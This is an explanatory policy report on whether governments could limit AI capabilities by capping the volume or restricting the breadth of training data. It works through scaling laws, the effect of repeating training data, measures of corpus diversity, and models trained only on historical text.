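# Regulating the breadth and volume of AI training data to limit what models can do

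## What training data is and what a limit on it could mean

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. For a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, this is mostly text, such as web pages, scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedias. Because a model gets its facts and skills from this data, a government worried about what models can do might limit how much data a developer uses, how wide a range the data covers, or which subjects appear in it. Judging any of these limits requires knowing what happens to the data between the open web and a working model.

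### From web page to tokens

Most developers of leading models disclose little about their data, but the Allen Institute for AI releases its Olmo models with the data and code used to build them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the data preparation.

The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. A program stripped the formatting code from each page and kept the text. Crude filters then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that was not in English, so they would remove a page about growing tomatoes if it were in Spanish. These filters removed about 85 percent of the documents.

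The next step removes duplicates, since the same text turns up on many sites and in many crawls. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. After further steps removed near-copies and long repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left, under 4 percent of the original number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a newer model. Its developers want the process to run fast and often, so they accept that it will remove some documents by mistake.

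If the tomato page survives, a classifier (a small program that sorts documents) assigns it to one of 24 topics, and a second classifier grades its quality. To decide how much to draw from each topic and source, the Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would work best. The result is the corpus, the whole body of data on which the developer trains the model. In Olmo 3's main corpus, web pages supply 76 percent of the text, academic documents 14 percent and computer code 7 percent, with mathematics and encyclopedias making up the rest. These shares have little to do with the proportions on the web, because the team used only a little over half of its web text but repeated its code about three times.

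Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. For example, "tomatoes" might become "tom" and "atoes". Data volume is usually measured in tokens. Olmo 3's cleaned web text contained about 8 trillion tokens, at four to five characters each, and the final training mixture from all sources contained 5.93 trillion.

### Pretraining, loss and compute

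Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and makes a small correction to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters. Olmo 3, for example, comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion.

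Loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one in a hundred would have a loss of 4.6. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to any particular skill. Ettinger and colleagues point out that small models may score no better than chance on tests of mathematics or code, so the team compared its trial models on a measure closely related to loss instead of test scores.

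Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI law, include the standard approximation for large language models of the common type:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations each parameter needs per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 10²⁴ FLOP.

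The formula matters for regulation because it shows that compute depends on model size as well as data. In worked examples from the European Commission, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much. A limit on compute therefore restricts the product of size and data, and the developer can trade one for the other. A limit on tokens caps D but leaves the developer free to build a bigger model.

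### The later stages

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training, on smaller datasets, shapes how it behaves and can add skills. The Olmo 3 team first trained the model to imitate worked answers, then used pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Between pretraining and post-training, the team also trained the model on about 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and added a shorter stage with long documents.

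The datasets used after pretraining are much smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the pretraining figure. But these datasets matter more than their size suggests. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material out of pretraining partly because it has an outsized effect on test results. A rule that covers only pretraining therefore doesn't restrict the later stages, where a small amount of data can have a large effect. A rule that limits the total number of tokens would barely constrain those stages either, because they use so few.

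### Three kinds of limit

"Limiting training data" can refer to at least three different policies, which restrict the amount of data, the range of subjects it covers, or specific content. A town could limit its library in the same ways. It could allow 1,000 books on any subjects, any number of books but only about gardening, or any books except manuals on making explosives.

The 1,000-book rule is a cap on volume. For a language model, the cap would be a maximum number of tokens, and the drafter would have to decide whether repeated text counts each time the model processes it. One model in the European Commission's examples was trained on a corpus of 61 billion tokens 164 times over, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Under a cap of 1 trillion, that model complies if the rule counts only distinct text but exceeds the cap about tenfold if the rule counts all the text processed.

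The gardening rule restricts breadth, meaning the range of subjects, sources, languages, periods and tasks in the data. Developers already limit breadth for their own reasons, as the Olmo team did when it kept only English. A legal restriction would go further and might, for example, allow a company to train a translation model only on contracts and court rulings.

The ban on explosives manuals excludes one subject. The developer removes the chosen material, a process called data filtering, and keeps the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers then went through the remaining documents slightly more than once, so the filtered model still trained on 550 billion tokens, the same volume as the unfiltered model.

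A cap on volume does not guarantee a narrow model, and it removes no particular subject unless the developer chooses to drop it. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks touch on nearly every subject, yet they account for only 0.04 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's main corpus. A cap that cut that corpus by 99 percent would still leave room for sixteen copies of the Olmo team's entire collection of both.

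### Other rules on the same data

Governments already regulate training data, but mostly for reasons unrelated to how capable a model becomes. Copyright law, for example, protects the people who made the material. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting owners who have reserved their rights, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Buying a licence for every chemistry textbook in print would solve a developer's copyright problem without limiting what its model could learn about chemistry.

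Privacy law protects the people whom the data describes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) wrote its guidance on AI to help EU institutions find and reduce risks to those people. Filters built to protect privacy look much like filters built to limit capability, but they pick out different documents. When the Olmo team screened its academic documents for personal information, it asked whether each was a type of document meant for the public. The team removed bank statements but kept conference papers, including the names and employers in them. A published paper on a dangerous virus would also pass that test.

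Rules against bias can conflict with a limit on breadth. *Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires the data behind systems that the law classes as high-risk to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it requires measures to find and correct biases. Meeting these requirements will often mean collecting more kinds of data. A drafter who wants narrower training data has to make sure that developers can comply with both rules.

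Privacy rules could also limit what models can do. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, note that strict enforcement of privacy law could shrink the stock of text that developers rely on to build larger models. But this would be a side effect, and regulators would not design privacy rules to achieve it.

### Why data, beside compute and testing

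Policy on the most capable models has so far relied mainly on thresholds for training compute and tests of the finished model. Compute has practical advantages over data. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before training starts, and the companies that run data centres may be able to confirm it from outside. The report also notes that compute predicts risk only loosely and that thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a continuous process, with a given level of capability needing less and less compute.

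Testing measures capability directly, but it comes late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A test also shows only the minimum a model can do, since a model may fail at a skill it has because the testers did not ask in the right way.

Data is an appealing target because regulators can act on it before training and distinguish it by content. A compute threshold counts a FLOP spent on poetry the same as one spent on virology, whereas a data filter might separate them. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly argue that removing harmful material addresses the root cause of a dangerous ability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives another reason to consider data. If compute limits alone cannot keep powerful models from spreading, regulators will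 need other targets, and data is one candidate. EU law already treats data as a sign of capability. The EU AI Act directs the Commission to consider the quality or size of the dataset, "for example measured through tokens", among other criteria when deciding whether to class a model with the most powerful ones. That provision sets no maximum, which would be a much larger step than using data as a warning sign.

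### The claim behind all three limits

Every limit on training data rests on the claim that training on less data makes a model weaker and training on narrower data makes its abilities narrower. Whether a limit is worth having depends on whether that claim holds for the particular limit and ability, and on whether anyone can check that developers comply.

The general claim that training data limits what a model can do is hard to dispute, since a model with no data can do nothing. But a token count alone is a poor guide to which of two models is stronger. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model comes close to Qwen 3, a Chinese model of the same size, on a range of tests, with about one sixth of the training tokens. The two models differ in much besides the volume of their training data, so the comparison does not show that Qwen 3's additional tokens were useless.

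Restricting the breadth of training data may produce a model that is poor at most tasks but very good at the one its data covers. Whether that is safe depends on the task. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on outlining a described object in a picture. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100, while a general one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data, but it is a reason to doubt that a narrow model will necessarily be weak.

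Hausenloy and colleagues argue for filtering subjects out of training data, but concede that some abilities may not trace back to particular training examples. If a model can work out part of an excluded subject from related ones, even a perfect filter would not fully remove its knowledge of that subject.

The properties that make data useful also make it hard to police. Data takes almost no effort to copy, many developers can use the same data at once, and a corpus fits on hard drives, whereas a large training run needs a building full of specialised chips. An inspector can examine what the developer declares, the finished model, or the training run while it happens. Checking is not entirely straightforward even when a developer publishes its data. The Olmo team lets anyone download its training data, but notes that the published mixtures are reconstructions of what the models saw during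 training.

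## Choosing a limit on the amount of data

A cap on volume needs a number, and choosing one means predicting how much worse a model gets when it trains on less text. Researchers make such predictions with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. Most of this work starts from a formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

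L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters (the P of the compute formula) and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to capture all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little text. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With β at 0.28, ten times as much text cuts the extra loss from too little text roughly in half.

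To find the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then chose the five values that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones, measuring error with the Huber loss, which keeps a few outlying runs from dominating the result. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

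A developer can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. The split is best when making the model 1 percent bigger would lower the loss as much as adding 1 percent more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with a similar amount of compute.

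### A tenfold cut, worked through

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a law caps training at 1.5 trillion. With the published constants, the model's loss without the cap would be about 1.86, which includes a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.084. The cap would raise the data penalty to 0.160 and the loss to about 1.93.

The developer can try to make up the difference with a bigger model. To get back to 1.86 in a single pass through the text, the size penalty has to fall from 0.083 to 0.007, which takes roughly 1,200 times as many parameters, or about 86 trillion. On these numbers, the cap looks almost impossible to overcome.

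But the constants are wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that the original program had stopped searching too early, which the original team confirmed. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty of a typical run by about 13 percent. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and these values produce a very different result for the same example.

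| Constants | Loss at 15 trillion tokens | Loss at 1.5 trillion | Parameters needed to match | Training compute, compared with the uncapped run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.86 | 1.93 | about 1,200 times (86 trillion) | about 120 times |
| Original, unrounded | 1.85 | 1.92 | about 97 times (6.8 trillion) | about 10 times |
| Refit | 1.93 | 1.97 | about 8 times (550 billion) | about 0.8 times |

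With the refit, a capped model would need 550 billion parameters to match the uncapped one, only slightly more than the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022. Training it would take about a fifth less compute than the original plan, because that plan used 214 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that make the best use of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train a small model for longer because it is cheap to run afterwards. On the refit numbers, then, the developer could still reach the same loss under the cap, but with a model about eight times as expensive to run.

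The refit is the better guide. Its constants imply a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla and with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, whereas the original constants imply about 70. But it's still imprecise. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate, and the example uses 30 times as much text as any run used to fit the formula. The additive form may also understate the effect of a text shortage on large models, because it assumes that the shortage raises their loss no more than a small model's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the effect grows with model size, in small experiments that repeated the same text many times. If the same is true at larger scales, the estimate of eight times is too low.

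Even so, 1,200 is not a reliable estimate. The formula already fitted badly for runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and a model with 86 trillion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens would have only about one token for every 57 parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* still prints the rounded constants, and a drafter who copied them would overestimate the parameters needed by a factor of about 150.

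The formula also implies that below a certain amount of data, no increase in model size can make up for the missing text, because the data penalty alone exceeds the uncapped model's two penalties combined. In this example, that threshold is about 460 billion tokens with the refitted constants and 1.3 trillion with the rounded ones. A drafter who wants a cap that bigger models can't overcome would therefore set it at very different levels depending on which constants they used.

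### Using the same text again

All of this assumes that the model sees each piece of text once. If the cap limits only distinct text, the developer can train on the same text repeatedly. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Further passes kept helping until around the sixteenth, then the gains faded quickly.

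Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ levels off at about 16 times U.

In the capped example, ten passes over 1.5 trillion tokens use the same compute as one pass over 15 trillion. By the formula, they are equivalent to 11.7 trillion tokens of new text. According to the refitted scaling law, this would reverse more than nine tenths of the increase in loss caused by the cap, without a bigger model. Four passes would reverse about two thirds.

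The formula by Muennighoff and colleagues assumes that an extra pass never does harm, but a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text (overfitting). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for repetition to the scaling law. In its simplest version the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, N is the size of the model and U is the amount of distinct text. The paper tests this by training the models that different laws predicted would be best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original law gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, which reached a loss of 3.02. The new law gave one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached a lower loss of 2.88.

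Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters that processes 15 trillion tokens, that is about ten passes. The developer's ten passes would then be worth about 8.3 trillion new tokens, not 11.7 trillion, but would still recover around four fifths of the performance lost to the data limit.

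These figures are rough, partly because the largest model behind Chai and Xiong's rule had 361 million parameters, and the model in the example has about 200 times as many. They also found that bigger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed corpus. With one billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer can't simply add the benefit of a bigger model to the benefit of repetition, because each makes the other less useful. A drafter can still conclude that repetition weakens a cap on distinct tokens. For a company with plenty of compute, a cap of 1.5 trillion distinct tokens may work more like a cap of 8 to 12 trillion. A cap on all tokens processed, including repeats, prevents this.

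### Scarce text and plenty of compute

Even without a cap, developers would be looking for ways to get more out of their text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. They asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

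Researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. Under the standard recipe, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the model worse. They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorising, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. With the other training settings tuned to match, loss kept falling as the models grew. Next they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The best loss with the standard recipe was 3.75. They estimated that loss could reach 3.43 with stronger weight decay and 3.17 with ensembles of ever larger models. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

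The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every prompt. But when the team trained one small model partly on the output of an ensemble eight times its size, the small model kept 83 percent of the gain from ensembling.

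In their most striking result, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical dataset. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They count this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but part of it comes from a weak comparison. Updating the model after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't have the benefit of that change. The result still weakens the case that allowing only a small amount of specialised text will keep a model weak in that specialty.

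Other teams have since added to these gains. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts their repetition penalty by about 70 percent. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text and had the model predict what came next. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

It is less clear whether this holds at the volumes a law would regulate. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the cap in the example. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays the same as the corpus grows, but they call the fits noisy. Researchers also disagree about whether a fixed corpus limits how big a model is worth building. Chai and Xiong conclude that it does, and for 500 million tokens they put the best size at 164 million parameters. Kim and colleagues had less than half as much text and still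 got better results by increasing model size up to 1.4 billion parameters. The findings probably differ because Chai and Xiong kept one training recipe throughout, while Kim and colleagues adjusted weight decay for each model size. If so, the limit depends on the recipe as well as the text, and will change as recipes improve.

Developers can also improve a model's performance without exceeding a cap on tokens. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that models commonly do better, up to a point, when they use more compute to answer a question, which requires no training text. If the cap covers only ordinary prose, the developer can add computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks unrelated to programming. Text generated by other models can also help a developer get more out of the permitted amount of data.

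### Why loss says little about particular skills

The tenfold cut in the example raises loss by about 0.04 under the refit. That number is hard to interpret because loss is an average over every kind of text. If the increase is spread evenly, the model gives each correct token a probability about 4 percent lower than before, and most users would never notice. But if the whole increase falls on 1 percent of the tokens, the loss on those tokens rises by about 4, which is enough to cut the probability of a correct token from one in two to less than one in a hundred. The average would be the same in both cases, but in the second the model might no longer be able to handle an entire subject.

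Lowering a model's loss can have uneven effects on its test scores. When Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317, its score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but by only 2.2 points on SciQ, a test of school science. Two of the eight measures didn't improve. In two of the comparisons by Lovelace and colleagues, the model with the lower loss on general text did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks.

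Loss is a reasonable guide to how good a model is in general. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone and ran skill tests only at the end, and the models with lower loss made fewer errors on average across three tests. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* also argues that differences in loss capture important abilities. But a government that sets a cap is usually worried about a specific ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, and no scaling law for general text predicts that.

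A cap might even strengthen some of the knowledge it is meant to limit. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models are more likely to memorise text that is duplicated or unusual. A developer who makes ten passes over a small corpus to get around a cap could end up with a model that knows less overall but remembers particular documents better. If one of those documents contains a dangerous recipe, the added risk outweighs the benefit of the model knowing less overall.

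### Where a cap would bind

The table below shows how much data several well-known models were trained on. The figures for Falcon and Llama 3 are the compute estimates listed by Gupta and colleagues, divided by six times each model's number of parameters. The last two rows use figures from the Olmo team and the European Commission's guidelines.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
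|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | about 3.5 trillion | about 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 214 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | about 170 |
| Smallest model in the Commission's examples | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

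The last four of these models have openly available weights (their trained parameters). A cap of 1.5 trillion tokens would have limited the training of all four. A cap of 10 trillion would have limited only Llama 3 and the smallest model, and a cap of 40 trillion would have limited none. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a drafter should collect newer figures before choosing a cap.

The supply of text sets another limit. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens and that the part of the web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion, though the second figure could be from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. The estimates describe the web in 2024, when the largest training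 sets held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would be using the entire stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

### Signs that the number is wrong

A cap is too high if it doesn't change anyone's plans. The obvious sign is that the largest declared training runs stay well below it. For distinct web text, a drafter can also compare the cap with the supply. Between 10 and 40 percent of Common Crawl is roughly 13 to 52 trillion tokens, so a cap of 60 trillion would restrict only developers who had found a lot of text elsewhere. A cap can also be too high even if developers use less text to comply with it, though this won't be visible in compliance figures. If their models score just as well as before, the developers have probably made up for the missing text by building bigger models or training on the same text repeatedly.

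A cap that is too low catches models that nobody is worried about. This is especially likely with token counts, because developers of small models often use the most tokens per parameter. A cap of 10 trillion tokens would block the 600-million-parameter model in the table but allow a 500-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which would take more than 200 times as much compute. If most of the developers who run into the cap are building models for phones, it is restricting the wrong models. Lowering the cap would make this worse, and raising it would also loosen the limit on large models. A limit that also took account of model size would avoid the problem, but it would be close to a limit on compute.

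A cap can become too loose or too strict as training methods change. At the start of 2022, a limit of 300 billion tokens would have seemed harmless, since none of the five large models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared with Chinchilla had used more than that. Developers were following an older scaling law that favoured huge models and relatively little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the newer Chinchilla scaling law was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model. The switch required far more text, so the same limit would suddenly have become severe.

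Research on data efficiency makes a fixed cap weaker each year. To measure this, a regulator could train reference models under the cap with the best current methods, then estimate how much text the methods in use when the law passed would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the cap gives a ratio of the kind Kim and colleagues calculate for their own training recipes. If the ratio reached five, a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens would restrict developers only as much as a cap of 7.5 trillion would have at the start. If the ratio was the same at every volume, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 300 billion tokens to restore its original effect on loss. The regulator would still need to test separately for the skills that prompted the law.

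## Measuring and limiting the range of data

A cap on tokens gives a regulator little control over which skills a model learns, because developers can still choose the text. A regulator could try to get that control by limiting the breadth of the data, but would need a way to measure breadth and evidence that the measure predicts what models can do.

### Putting a number on breadth

The simplest measure is the number of domains (subjects or sources) in the corpus. It is easy to check, but it ignores the size of each domain. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of ten sources and about 54 billion tokens, built to train TypewriterLM, a model trained only on English text from 1700 to 1913. One source, a collection of digitised books from Harvard's library, supplies 97.68 percent of the tokens. The four smallest together supply about 0.002 percent,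 but a count of sources gives each of them the same weight as the Harvard books.

Entropy takes size into account. If pᵢ is the share of tokens that comes from source i, then the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e^H is the effective number of sources, meaning the number of equally large sources that would give the same entropy. Ten equal sources score 10. In the TypewriterLM corpus, the Harvard books add 0.023 to H, a British Library collection adds 0.069 and the other eight sources add 0.039 between them. H is therefore 0.131, and the effective number of sources is 1.14.

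Counting collections makes the corpus look about as narrow as a corpus can be. But the Harvard books include literature, science, law and philosophy, so counting subjects would give the same text a very different score.

| How the TypewriterLM corpus is divided | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Both book collections as one category, other sources separately | 1.05 |
| The ten sources as Luo and colleagues list them | 1.14 |
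| As above, with the Harvard books split evenly into 4 subjects | 4.4 |
| As above, with the Harvard books split evenly into 20 subjects | 21 |

The even splits are hypothetical, and a realistic split would score lower, but the score depends far more on the categories than on the text. Modern corpora have the same problem. Olmo 3's main corpus scores only about 2.2 if it is divided into web pages, academic documents, code and everything else. A corpus taken entirely from Common Crawl touches on almost everything people write about online, yet it scores 1, the lowest possible score, because it has only one source. A developer facing a limit on this score would have an incentive to argue for broad categories.

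Embeddings allow range to be measured without categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a document, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn these similarities into an effective number of different items. They put the similarity of every pair of documents into a table, divide every entry by the number of documents and calculate the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The eigenvalues replace the shares in the entropy formula. Two identical documents score 1 and two unrelated ones score 2. At a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 1.22. At a similarity of 0.5, the score is 1.75.

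Measuring range by the distance between document embeddings replaces disagreement over categories with disagreement over which embedding model to use. One model may group documents mainly by subject and another by language or writing style, and a page full of scanning errors may be placed far from a clean page on the same topic. A regulator would have to name an embedding model in the rule, and developers could then choose documents that this model happens to place close together.

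All of these scores also change little in response to small amounts of material. Adding a new subject that makes up 0.1 percent of a corpus raises the effective number by less than 1 percent. In a corpus of 54 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 54 million tokens, enough for several hundred books on explosives.

### Models that have read only old text

The best available test of breadth comes from models trained on text from before a certain date. Their training data includes plenty of English on many older subjects but nothing about computers or antibiotics. The largest in this comparison is talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its corpus includes books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

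For comparison, the developers trained a "modern twin" called talkie-web on FineWeb, a dataset of filtered web pages. According to its release page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin has the same architecture and was also trained on 260 billion tokens. The two models therefore match in size, data volume and compute (about 2 × 10²² FLOP each). Their training texts differ in several ways, including period, subject mix, writing style and the number of scanning errors.

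On average, talkie-1930 did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, and talkie-1930 was weaker mainly in knowledge. So limiting the text to one period restricted what the model knew much more than its general ability to handle language and numbers.

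The source scores rank these two corpora in the wrong order. FineWeb comes from a single source, so talkie-web's corpus has an effective number of 1. The talkie-1930 corpus draws on at least six types of publication and would score higher, even though talkie-web has more knowledge.

Luo and colleagues tested talkie-1930 and their own TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that was trained on about 140 billion tokens, counting 2.59 passes over its corpus. They compared these with two models trained on modern text, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and the much newer Qwen3-4B. The tests included ARC, which covers school science and has an easy and a hard part, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25 percent on each.

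| Model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL both score only about three points better than guessing on the hard science questions. Luo and colleagues take the closeness of the two scores as a sign that TypewriterLM has real reasoning ability, but scores this near chance are weak evidence of it.

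The last column is more informative. The researchers first removed HellaSwag questions that required later knowledge, which barely changed most scores. They then had a modern language model rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM scored about 4 points higher on the rewritten questions than on the same kind of question in modern English, while Qwen3-4B scored about 12 points lower. On the rewritten questions, talkie-1930 came within two points of Qwen3-4B.

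Much of the apparent weakness of the old-text models on this test therefore came from the wording of the questions. A regulator who tests a narrowly trained model with ordinary modern questions could conclude that the limit removed an ability when the model only has trouble with the phrasing. A user who phrased the question differently might still get a good answer.

These models also test only one dimension of breadth. Their text covers a limited period but includes law, science, trade and fiction, so their good results on language tasks are weak evidence of how a model trained only on contracts would perform.

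### Separating breadth from volume and bad scans

Volume can't explain the gap between talkie-1930 and its twin, since both processed the same number of tokens. But volume probably explains part of the difference between the old-text models. By the usual formula, talkie-1930 took about 3.3 times as much compute to train as TypewriterLM, and it had almost twice as many parameters. Those differences alone could account for its higher scores. The gap between talkie-1930 and Qwen3-4B is even harder to interpret, because Qwen3-4B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, well over a hundred times as many as talkie-1930.

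Scanning errors are a bigger obstacle. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page in an old-text corpus has to go through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into text. Levine and colleagues tested the effect by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. A model trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by hand. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. If talkie-1930's whole corpus matches the quality of that cleaned text, its 260 billion tokens were equivalent to roughly 180 billion hand-transcribed tokens.

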